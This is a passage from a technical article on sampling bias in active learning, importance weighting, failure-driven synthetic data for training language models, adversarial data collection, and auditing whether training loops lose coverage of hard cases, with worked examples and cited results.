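| 2 | 5% | + | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | Left half −, right half + | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random sample may well come entirely from the two large groups. The first threshold then lies between them, in group 3, and the examples closest to it are also in group 3. Each new label moves the threshold only slightly within that group, so the next query comes from there too. The learner settles at 5% error, although 2.5% is possible.

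Active learning misses group 2, the second from the left. The classifier labels the whole group "−", and the group is far enough from the threshold that this label seems certain. The selection rule therefore treats group 2 as no more uncertain than group 1.

Dasgupta's result holds no matter how many labels the learner requests, because it assumes an endless supply of examples from group 3. In a pool of 100,000 examples, the learner would run out of them only after requesting about 5,000 labels.

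A larger random start makes the problem less likely. Increasing the starting sample from 20 to 100 examples reduces the chance of it containing nothing from group 2 from 36% to 0.6%. But a group that makes up 0.1% of the data would be absent from 100 random examples 90% of the time. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse when examples have many features, because there are more places where a group could be missed.

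One fix is to track every classifier that is still plausible, instead of only the best one. If all the labels so far come from groups 1 and 4, any threshold between those groups remains possible. These thresholds classify group 2 differently, so the learner selects it for labeling. This works for thresholds on a line, but tracking every plausible neural network isn't practical.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

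*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) corrects the bias by weighting labeled examples. Examples arrive one at a time, and a rule assigns each a probability p of being labeled. If the learner requests the label, the example counts 1/p times in training, so an example with a 10% chance of selection represents ten like it.

Suppose that 1,000 examples arrive from Dasgupta's four groups, and the rule sets p to 1 in group 3 and 0.1 everywhere else. On average:

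| Group | Examples | Labels bought | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 450 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 450 | 45 | 10 | 450 |

The learner collects 145 labels, and the weights restore the original proportions. The learner picks the better threshold because its weighted error is 2.5%, compared with 5% for the threshold in group 3.

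Without the weights, the learner would still choose the worse threshold even after seeing group 2, because that threshold gets only five of the 145 labelled examples wrong (3.4%), while the better one gets 25 wrong (17%). Occasionally querying regions where the learner is confident is therefore not enough if training treats all labels equally.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the learner eventually finds the best available classifier for any data, as long as p never falls below some fixed minimum m above zero. In the worst case, the learner could need up to 2/m² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 200 times as many when m is 0.1. In their experiments, the method needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary learning.

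A very low minimum also makes the results noisy. If p were 0.01 outside group 3, there would be about a 60% chance of getting no labels from group 2 among the 1,000 examples, and any label from group 2 would count 100 times.

### An unbiased estimate from a pool

Weighting by 1/p is simple when examples arrive in a stream. In a pool, each selected example leaves the pool, which changes the probabilities for the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If a learner buys M labels from a pool of N examples, the weight of the m-th example it picks is

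v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ]

Here q is the probability that the rule picked that example at that step. The average of weight × loss over the M labelled examples is an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on the data. The weights are all 1 if every remaining example is equally likely to be picked at each step, or if the learner labels the whole pool.

For a small example, take a pool of three, where the model's loss is 0.9 on A and 0.3 on both B and C. The true average is 0.5. The learner buys two labels. Its first pick is A half the time, and B or C a quarter of the time each. The second pick keeps the same relative odds between the two examples left. If A comes first, its weight is 1 + ½ × (1/(3 × 0.5) − 1), or 0.83. The possible results are:

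| Examples picked | Chance | Plain average loss | Weighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B or C | 50% | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| B or C, then A | 33% | 0.60 | 0.513 |
| B and C, in either order | 17% | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.55 | 0.500 |

The plain average is too high because the rule is more likely to pick the high-loss example. The weighted estimate is right on average and varies less. Farquhar and colleagues show that weighting often reduces variance when the rule is good at finding high-loss examples.

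The weights can't correct for examples that the rule never picks. The expected estimate then falls short of the truth by

(1/N) × the sum of the losses on those examples

In Dasgupta's example, suppose the rule picks only from group 3. The threshold there is wrong on all of group 2, but the estimate includes none of those errors, so that threshold's estimated error is 0% instead of 5%. The better threshold has an estimated error of 2.5%, so the weighted estimate would still be lower for the worse threshold.

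Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every example a chance of being labelled. One turns the scores into probabilities, so that examples with higher scores are more likely, but not certain, to be picked. The other picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the top scorer. Both remove the bias, but the second makes poor use of the labels when the goal is to estimate error. With a pool of 10,000, 500 labels and an ε of 0.1, a typical random pick has a weight of nearly 10, while a typical top scorer has a weight of about 0.03. The 90% of labels chosen by score would account for only about 2% of the total weight.

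*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text annotation with language models, includes a smoother mixture that samples texts in proportion to their predicted error and adds 10% uniform sampling. With such a mixture, no weight in Farquhar and colleagues' formula can exceed 10, and the labels chosen by score still contribute to the estimate.

### When correcting the bias does harm

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, training on an unbiased estimate of the loss improved linear regression, as expected, but not neural networks. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty and had about 80,000 parameters, on images of handwritten digits with uneven classes and some wrong labels. Correcting the bias slightly worsened both loss and accuracy on the test set. In further tests with clothing images, balanced digit classes and a different kind of network,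 the correction made little difference or did slight harm.

They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A neural network can overfit its training examples, which makes its training loss too low. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the loss too high. Removing the second error leaves nothing to offset the first. Linear regression overfits much less, so the bias from selecting hard examples was the larger problem there.

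This is good evidence against applying the weights automatically when training a neural network. But the results are averages over whole test sets, which could hide the loss of a small group. Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to matter more in highly imbalanced datasets.

The case for the weights is stronger when the goal is to evaluate a finished model, because without training there is no overfitting to cancel. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used the weights to estimate the loss of Llama 2 models on text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels. A second model, sometimes much smaller, predicted which examples were worth labelling. Across four datasets and four model set-ups, the median error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. The method did badly in one set-up on film reviews, which Berrada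 and colleagues traced to many wrong labels. A wrong label on an apparently easy example is particularly disruptive because the example can have both a high loss and a large weight. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses the same estimator.

### Little bias between large classes

In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019), Prabhu, Dognin and Singh examined which examples uncertainty sampling collects. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million training examples, mostly choosing texts by entropy. They compared FastText.zip, a small and fast neural classifier, with Naive Bayes, an older statistical method.

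To check for class bias, they measured the entropy of the class shares in each batch of selected texts, which is highest when every class is equally common:

| Dataset | Highest possible | FastText.zip batches | Naive Bayes batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sogou News (5 classes) | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 2.64 | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| AG News (4 classes) | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

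The neural classifier's batches were fairly balanced. On AG News, class shares of 38%, 25%, 22% and 15% would give an entropy of 1.33. The Naive Bayes batches were more lopsided, but the imbalances mostly evened out over the run.

The starting sample also mattered much less for the neural classifier. On the Yelp reviews, 43% of the texts selected by two of its runs were the same when the runs started from different samples, and 44% when they started from the same one. For Naive Bayes, the figures were 16% and 100%. The neural classifier's weaker dependence on its starting sample is reassuring, because Dasgupta's learner fails due to what its first sample leaves out.

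But the classes in these datasets were equally common to begin with. In AG News, each class is a quarter of the data, so a random starting sample would almost certainly include all four. We can infer little from the results about a group that makes up 1% of the data, or about a small group within a class.

### Starting with part of a rare class

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested that harder case. They fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to find documents from a class that made up about 1% of a collection. Random sampling is a poor way to start because labelling 1,000 random documents would yield only about ten from the target class. In practice, people search for keywords, which find some parts of the class and miss others. For news about contraception, even a seemingly precise search term like "birth control" finds articles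 that lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

Silcock and Löwe simulated this by leaving known parts of the target class out of the starting sets. In one task, the target was hate speech against any religious group, but all 50 target comments in the starting set were about Muslims. Of the 424 target comments in the training data, 240 were about other groups. Each round then selected 100 more comments to label.

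On average over 25 runs, the classifier trained with least-confidence sampling found 2% of the 63 test comments about the omitted groups, or roughly one comment. Uncertainty-based methods did worse than random sampling. Dasgupta's problem can therefore occur in a pretrained language model as well as with points on a line.

But this didn't happen in every task. On AG News, the target class combined world news and sport, and the starting set contained only world news. Almost every method found the sports articles, and uncertainty sampling was among the best methods for classifying the news overall. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the choice of method matters more when the target class is harder to identify, as with hate speech.

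### Asking for examples that look different

Diversity-based querying looks for examples unlike those that already have labels, whether or not the model is confident about them. Silcock and Löwe tested several methods of this kind:

- Core-Set picks the example farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, then repeats.
- Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then picks those it most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
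- BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty by choosing a varied set of examples that would each change the model in a different way.

In Dasgupta's example, Core-Set would soon pick from group 2, because no labelled example is nearby. With a language model, distance is measured between the model's internal representations of the examples. A method like this can still miss a group if the model represents it almost the same way as a group that already has labels.

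Discriminative active learning found 55% of the test comments about the omitted groups, or about 35 of the 63. Its F1, which combines the share of targets a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, wasn't significantly different from the best method's, so F1 alone would not have shown most of its advantage. But more than four in five of the comments each classifier flagged were false alarms, so even the best result is far from a usable hate-speech detector.

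Silcock and Löwe also tried to improve the method by balancing the selection between comments the classifier predicted were hate speech and comments it predicted were not. The balanced selection contained fewer comments about the omitted groups. Balancing relies on the classifier's own predictions, which brings back some of the original problem.

### Paying for labels that teach nothing

Uncertainty sampling can also fail by collecting too many hard cases. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photos. Across five models and four datasets, no method reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

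To find out why, they drew data maps like those of Swayamdipta and colleagues. In the full question-answering datasets, 25% to 30% of the examples were hard to learn, meaning that the model's confidence in the right answer stayed low throughout training. Active learning selected many of these first and moved to easier examples only as the hard ones ran out.

Few of the hard examples were labelling mistakes. Karamcheti and colleagues read a sample of them and sorted them into recurring types:

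- questions that required reading text in the photo, such as the first word on a car
- questions that required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol
- vague questions, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things
- questions that required several steps of reasoning

"Mind Your Outliers!" uses the term "collective outliers" for questions that differ from the rest of the data but resemble each other. Uncertainty-based methods chose these questions because the model had little confidence in its answers. Core-Set, which selects for diversity, also chose them because they looked unlike the labelled questions, and it kept choosing them because the model never learned to represent them well.

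When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, starting with examples that had low confidence and low variability, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage shrank when they removed a quarter, and further when they removed a tenth. They attribute the improvement to removing outliers, but half the pool is much more than the 25% to 30% that were hard to learn. The rest of the removed examples probably included many very easy ones, whose removal may also have helped.

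This was a diagnosis rather than a usable method, because drawing the map required labels for the whole pool. Discarding every such question would also be a bad idea, because a person who uses an app to describe photos may well need it to read a sign. Models in 2021 often could not read text in images, but many can now, so these questions were unlearnable only for the models of the time.

### Active learning with language models

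Researchers have long disagreed about whether active learning beats random selection. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) describe three earlier comparisons that each found a different uncertainty-based method best, two that found other methods better, and one in which random sampling beat most of the methods in 89% of the experiments. After comparing 4.6 million combinations of settings themselves, they argue that much of the disagreement comes from differences in set-up. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed language-technology researchers and practitioners and found that uncertainty about whether active learning reduces costs was still a main obstacle to its use, as it had been more than 15 years earlier.

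Some recent studies use active learning to choose which pairs of answers to label when training a language model on preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on pairs of their own answers, and another model judged which answer was better. The active method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

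Active selection did help when training was unstable. With one small model and one judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with enormous variation between runs, while active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that stronger models need this protection less because their own answers already supply varied and useful pairs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its selection methods matched or beat static baselines with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Two of these methods select pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than simply the comparisons a model finds hardest. The two studies also used different baselines and training procedures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

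Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used majority votes as labels in reinforcement learning on maths problems, as Shafayat and colleagues had done. Performance again collapsed after early gains. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems on which the most common answer was wrong, so these confident mistakes were the main cause.

They then asked which wrong votes were most worth correcting. For each problem, they compared the advantages that GRPO would give the attempts under the vote with those it would give under the true answer. Their score is the distance between these two lists of advantages, meaning the square root of the sum of squared differences. With eight attempts, it works out like this:

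| Attempts with the most common (wrong) answer | Attempts with the right answer | Attempts with other wrong answers | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would give low priority to the problem in the first row because seven of the eight attempts agree, but this score puts it at the top. In a preliminary test, correcting the wrong votes with the largest distances gave the greatest improvement. Training still collapsed when the team chose which wrong votes to correct at random or by the spread of the model's answers.

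Computing the distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train small classifiers to predict the distance from the attempts. With labels for only 20% of the problems, this method did better than voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

The last two rows show a remaining gap. If none of the eight attempts is right, the distance is small or zero, because GRPO has no correct attempt to reward even when the correct answer is available. The method requests labels for the unreliable problems with the largest predicted distances and drops the other unreliable ones from training. It can therefore find confident mistakes on problems the model sometimes solves, but it is unlikely to request labels for problems the model never solves.

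## Collecting new data from failures instead of successes

Wang and colleagues' method devotes few labels to problems that a model never solves. Other developers start from the examples a model gets wrong. They work out what those examples have in common, generate or gather more of the same kind, check the answers and train the model again. In principle this makes hard cases more common in the data, but the outcome depends on what counts as a failure and how well the developers check the new examples.

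### From failed maths problems to new ones

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a loop of this kind for reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on a fixed set of maths problems and recorded each problem's pass rate in every epoch. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, they used the 12,000 problems in MATH-12k. They counted a problem as a weakness if its pass rate never reached 50% and had a downward slope across epochs.

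A problem with pass rates of 40%, 30% and 20% meets both conditions. One that climbs from 0% to 40% doesn't, because the model is learning it. A problem that stays at 0% doesn't either, because its slope is zero. The rule is meant to include problems the model consistently fails, but the formula as written leaves out problems the model never solves.

The weaknesses then become seeds for new problems:

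1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists the concepts behind each failed problem, such as distances in three dimensions, and writes new problems that combine concepts from the same branch of maths.
2. Two language models rate each new problem for qualities such as accuracy and solvability. A single "bad" rating removes it.
3. A reasoning model solves the problem several times. If at least half of its answers agree, the shared answer becomes the answer key. Otherwise the team drops the problem.
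4. The model in training attempts the problem several times, and the team keeps it if the pass rate is in a middle range, such as 25% to 75%.

Branches with higher failure rates get more new problems. If the model fails 20% of geometry problems and 10% of algebra problems, geometry gets twice as many. The team generated 40,000 problems for each model, added them to the original set and continued training.

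Step 4 is meant to avoid training on problems that give GRPO no gradient, so the loop starts from failures but trains on new problems of medium difficulty.

### How much the new problems helped

The baseline model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. Scores are averages over eight maths benchmarks. Two of these are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, so a score from one attempt per problem is noisy. Liang and colleagues also give AIME scores averaged over 32 attempts, and the last column uses those instead:

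| Model size | Original problems only | With new problems | Gain | Gain with 32 attempts on AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32 billion | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

More than half of the largest model's 7.7-point gain came from AIME 2025, where its score rose by 33.3 points with one attempt but by only 7.2 points over 32 attempts.

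The 7-billion-parameter baseline was also trained repeatedly on the same 12,000 problems, while the other model had 40,000 new ones. Some of the gain could therefore have come from having more problems of any kind. To check, the team selected 40,000 existing problems from a large collection, either at random or by similarity to the model's weaknesses. The targeted problems gave better results. The model quickly learned to solve the random ones on every attempt, after which they provided no gradient.

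The loop also relies on capable helper models. When a 14-billion-parameter model did every step itself, its average rose by only 1.2 points over the baseline, and its AIME scores over 32 attempts fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points. Liang and colleagues note that the original training problems already suited AIME, and that problems written by a model of this size may be too simple to help at that level.

### From failed examples to weak skills

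A problem that a model fails may require several skills, and the failure alone doesn't show which one is missing. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, infer the missing skill from the pattern of right and wrong answers over many problems. Their method, KITE, uses a statistical model from educational testing called DINA. DINA assumes that students answer a question correctly only if they have every skill it needs, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses.

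Suppose a model gets three questions about fractions right, then fails one that needs both fractions and calendar arithmetic. Assume that it initially has a 50% chance of having mastered each skill, that it fails 10% of the questions it has the skills for, and that it guesses 20% of the others correctly. After these four answers, the chance that it has mastered fractions is 98% and the chance that it has mastered calendar arithmetic is 12%, so new questions should be about calendar arithmetic.

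Luo and colleagues found that after Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic data, it was better at some of its strong skills, such as money and finance, but worse at some of its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

In KITE, the model writes questions aimed at its weak skills, with added randomness to make them less predictable. The team keeps questions on which the model's own answers show moderate disagreement, and a stronger model checks the answers. In each round, the team trains a fresh copy of the original model on all the data so far.

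After five rounds of KITE, all five models tested averaged slightly higher across four benchmarks than when trained on the initial human data alone, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Neither targeting weak skills nor selecting questions by disagreement was enough on its own to produce these gains. An earlier method that targeted weak skills without this selection scored about the same as training on the human data. With selection but no weakness profile, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.2%, compared with 45.2% for the full method and 43.5% before any training.

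The team didn't measure individual skills again after using KITE, so these averages don't show whether the weak skills recovered. The skill labels came from a language model, and no expert validated them.

Counting right and wrong answers works only for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. For other tasks, *CRAFT* (2026) identifies a model's weak capabilities by checking which individual requirements in a marking scheme the model fails to meet.

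### Gaps in the data and observed errors

A model's failures reveal its weaknesses only on inputs it has been given. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small document-reading model, therefore separates two reasons for generating data. "Failure-driven" synthesis starts from confirmed errors, while "coverage-driven" synthesis adds kinds of page that are scarce in the data, such as calligraphy or tables with unusual headers, whether or not the model has failed on them.

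The developers look for errors in parts of a page where other document-reading models agree but their own model gives varying answers. They compare its output with a verified transcription and sort the mistakes into patterns, such as trouble with merged table cells. An AI agent then rebuilds each difficult part with different text, fonts and layout, keeping whatever made it difficult.

Like uncertainty sampling, this search misses confident mistakes. If the model misreads a symbol the same way every time, its answers agree and the example never becomes a candidate.

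Before analysing errors, the developers split the difficult examples by source document into a training set and a frozen validation set. Near-duplicates and generated variants stay in the same set as their source. Otherwise the model could appear to have overcome a weakness only because it had trained on variants of the validation pages. The developers retrain with each new batch of data, evaluate on the validation set, and check that nothing else has got worse. They don't treat the validation set as a final test, because they use it repeatedly to decide which data to keep.

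The finished model scored 96.83 on OmniDocBench, a test of page transcription, just behind the leader's 96.87. Reinforcement learning on hard examples had raised its score from 96.47. But the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* doesn't compare training with and without failure-driven synthesis, so the contribution of that synthesis is unknown. On the developers' own information-extraction test, the model beat a larger general-purpose model on five of six document types but lost on invoices, with 65% accuracy against 77%.

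One direct comparison found little advantage in targeting a model's weaknesses. *IndustryLLM* (2026) trained one copy of a 2-billion-parameter model on 25,000 question-and-answer pairs about its weaknesses, and another on 25,000 pairs sampled evenly from the same kind of material. The targeted version scored 0.0113 higher and had a win rate of 51.6%.

### When the failure is not the model's fault

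A low pass rate may just mean the label is wrong, as with the hard-to-learn examples on a data map. A loop that generates variants of failures can then use much of its budget on variants of mislabeled examples.

The downward-trend rule may even favour mislabelled problems, because as a model improves, it gives the true answer more often and so matches a wrong answer key less often. Liang and colleagues reuse only the concepts from a failed problem, which keeps the wrong answer out of the new data, but wrong labels can still badly distort how the budget is divided. Suppose a model truly fails 5% of the problems in each of two branches of maths, and another 5% of the problems in one branch have wrong labels. That branch appears to have twice the failure rate and gets two thirds of the new problems.

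New problems can also be impossible. One generated example describes a triangle in which D is the midpoint of side BC, yet BD is 3 longer than DC. The problem still has an answer key, 15/2. The model never matched that answer, so the difficulty filter would remove the problem.

A second example, which the team labels "hard", also seems to be impossible, because it describes a line through the centre of a circle as a tangent to that circle. The model matched the problem's answer key 6.25% of the time, so the 25% to 75% filter would remove it too, along with any sound problem with the same pass rate.

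The filter also catches many wrong answer keys, because the model in training rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key. Liang and colleagues tested this with a teacher they describe as generally weaker than the student. The student improved in all seven branches of maths, but the teacher had been better than the student in six of them before training. In geometry, the only branch where the teacher was weaker, the student gained just 0.7 points.

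Some teams have people correct the failures before generating variants of them. *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models in Key Information Extraction via Scene-Aware Document Synthesis* (2026) describes a team that gathered errors from tests and from a document system in daily use, and had people annotate all of them before it generated any variants.

### Fixes that go too far

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct label. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from Forge, a loop that revises a model's prompts and generates training examples from the same failures. For one question, the model had to name the actor who played Marty McFly and co-hosted an awards ceremony. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key listed "Michael Andrew Fox".

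If every new example also required a full birth name, the system might start giving birth names everywhere. Forge therefore generates four kinds of variant:

| Variant | What the new question asks for | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive: the fix applies | The full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative: the fix would be wrong | The professional name of an awards host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
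| Boundary: one detail changes the answer | The professional name of the actor in the original question | Michael J. Fox |
| Stress: distractions surround the answer | The full name of the writer of "Manic Monday", among articles about other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

The original failure is also questionable, since most people would accept "Michael J. Fox" as an answer. The boundary variant at least teaches the system when each form of the name is right.

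Yuan and Qian added the parts of Forge one at a time and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks:

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompts | 55.66 |
| Revised prompts | 64.17 |
| Plus new examples based on random training examples | 62.38 |
| Plus a record of recurring failures to guide the new examples | 68.24 |
| Plus the four kinds of variant | 72.18 |

Extra examples helped when they came from failures and did harm when they came from random seeds. The last row fits the idea that contrasting examples prevent over-broad fixes. But that step introduced all four kinds at once, and no version used positive variants alone, so the gain could have come from greater variety.

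When the team trained a model's weights with GRPO, adding the new examples to the original data also raised scores, by 8, 4 and 8 points on three benchmarks. The team did not compare this with adding an equal number of other new examples.

### People who try to fool a model

Before language models could write good training examples, researchers paid people to look for failures. In adversarial data collection, a worker writes an example, sees the model's answer and earns a bonus if the model is wrong. Workers can find weaknesses that no existing test covers, but the bonus also encourages them to keep using any trick that works.

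Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised trial of this method. They assigned workers at random to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either to fool a model or without seeing one. Some of the workers trying to fool a model faced BERT, and others faced a model called ELECTRA. The team then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each for the BERT part of the trial, and three of about 14,700 each for the ELECTRA part. These are some of the results for RoBERTa trained on the BERT sets. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

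| Training questions | Earlier adversarial test | DROP | NewsQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those that fooled BERT | 30.2 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 60.0 |
| A random choice from the same workers | 31.3 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 20.0 | 24.4 | 44.0 | 66.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the first two tests, both collected adversarially, and worsened them on the other two. When BERT itself was trained, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets.

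Keeping only the questions that the model failed made the data worse, even though the same people had written them. A random selection of questions did better in every column.

The range of questions had also narrowed. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, there were 148 "when" questions in the ordinary set, 103 in the random selection of adversarial questions, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them.

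Mixing in older data prevented only part of the damage. When the team added the questions that fooled BERT to the 23,100 questions it had first trained on, BERT scored 72.2% on the original task, about the same as when they added ordinary questions instead. But on SQuAD it scored 47.6%, compared with 57.0% when they added ordinary questions.

Training on failures doesn't always weaken a model's other abilities. In *APT*, Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on the models' own mistakes plus an equal number of similar examples retrieved from general data. Average scores on general tasks changed by less than half a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on mistakes and retrieved examples changed them just as little, so this stability didn't depend on APT's training method.

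### Why 20 rounds gave a different answer from one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about adversarial collection. Workers wrote statements that did or didn't follow from one of ten passages. One group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after each round, a second group faced a fixed model, and a third saw no model. The team then trained models on each group's statements and tested them on statements about the same passages, most of which were written by experts in the task.

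Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but adding more after that helped little. After 20 rounds, training on data from the group facing the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but the team still judged them better value.

The difference from the earlier trial has several likely causes. One is that this study collected about 690 examples per passage, while the BERT part of the trial by Kaushik and colleagues collected about three. With so many statements to write about one passage, ordinary workers probably ran out of new ideas, while those offered the bonus kept looking for them. This matches the theory of Sorscher and colleagues that hard examples become more useful once there is plenty of data.

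Retraining also made workers find new types of questions, because a retrained model learns to handle the ones that fooled it. With a fixed model, the same type of question keeps earning bonuses. The fixed-model group's data was less varied than the retrained-model group's, but after 20 rounds it still gave better results than ordinary data, so retraining explains only part of the improvement.

The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues looked for improvement on other datasets, while Wallace and colleagues looked mainly at the same ten passages. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two outside datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data left accuracy about the same as before the first round.

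Only the first study found that adversarial data lowered scores elsewhere. The models in the 20-round study had already trained on three large ordinary datasets, which may have prevented a similar drop. In the question-answering trial, even the mixed training set had only two original questions for each adversarial one.

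## How to tell whether coverage of hard cases is shrinking

Kaushik and colleagues detected the harm from adversarial questions by also testing their models on ordinary questions from other datasets. A loop's own scores can't show this kind of loss. In the three-group pool, the average pass rate rose as hard problems disappeared, because it covered only the examples still in the pool.

Loops that select uncertain examples have the opposite bias. Their labelled examples are harder than usual, so the model looks worse than it is.

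### Estimating accuracy from labels the loop chose

Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, tested whether a team could correct for this bias without buying extra labels. They used an easy problem, with two equally common classes spread along a line in overlapping bell curves. The best possible classifier gets about 93% right. They took 10, 30 or 50 labels at random, mostly from hard examples, or mostly from easy ones, and compared five estimates of accuracy:

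- the classifier's average confidence in its own predictions
- cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the labels and tests on the other third, three times over
- cross-validation with each label weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection
- cross-validation after the classifier has labelled the remaining examples itself
- a more cautious confidence estimate that allows for having few labels nearby

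Kottke and colleagues found that plain cross-validation worked well with 50 random labels. When most of the labelled examples were hard, its estimate was too low, and neither weighting nor self-labelling fixed this. The classifier's confidence came close to the truth on the hard examples, but only because overconfidence happened to offset their difficulty. They concluded that no estimate was reliable.

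Each set-up had only one run and few labels, so this is weak evidence against weighting in general. Weighted estimates are right on average but can be far off in any one run. But a team with a real loop also gets only one run, so its estimates can be far off too.

### Setting up an audit

A more dependable approach is to pay for some labels that the loop has no part in choosing:

1. Before the first round, draw a random sample of the inputs the model is supposed to handle. Don't draw it from the loop's own pool, which may already lack some groups.
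2. Keep these items, and near-copies of them, out of the training data, the seed examples and the prompts for generating new data.
3. Have a fixed reference model attempt each item many times, sort the items into difficulty groups by pass rate, and never change the groups.
4. After every round, test the new model on the items with the same settings and number of attempts, and report each group separately.

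Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, used groups like these to study reinforcement learning on maths problems. The reference model was the original Qwen2.5-7B, with 256 attempts per problem:

| Group | Reference model's pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Easy | Above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% |

Zhou measured the original model's pass@256 on a separate set of attempts. Reusing the attempts that defined the groups would make coverage seem to shrink even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose a team selects problems with a true pass rate of 0.4% that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its coverage on those attempts is 100% because of how the problems were selected, but the same model would solve only about 64% of them in another 256 attempts.

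A small change in the overall score can hide a large change in a small group of problems. On a competition-maths test, training more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, pass@256 on the boundary group fell by 39 points, though the size of that fall is uncertain because the paper reports more lost problems in that group than in all groups combined.

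Sorting the items again with each new model can hide losses completely. Suppose "easy" means a pass rate of at least 50%, and the only change in a round is that one problem's pass rate falls from 60% to 40%:

| | Pass rates of easy problems | Average | Pass rates of hard problems | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 90%, 90%, 60% | 80% | 20%, 10%, 0% | 10% |
| After, original groups | 90%, 90%, 40% | 73% | 20%, 10%, 0% | 10% |
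| After, sorted again | 90%, 90% | 90% | 40%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 17.5% |

With new groups, both averages go up even though the model has only got worse.

The same reference model can sort each round's training data by difficulty. A falling share of hard examples is an early warning, possibly before the next model has lost anything. But group shares don't measure the quality of the examples. They also can't show the loss of a group that nobody defined, so it helps to record topic, language and source as well as difficulty.

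### Counting solved problems

The share of problems solved at least once is the simplest measure of what a model can still do, but it depends on the number of attempts. To compare rounds fairly, a team can estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c are correct:

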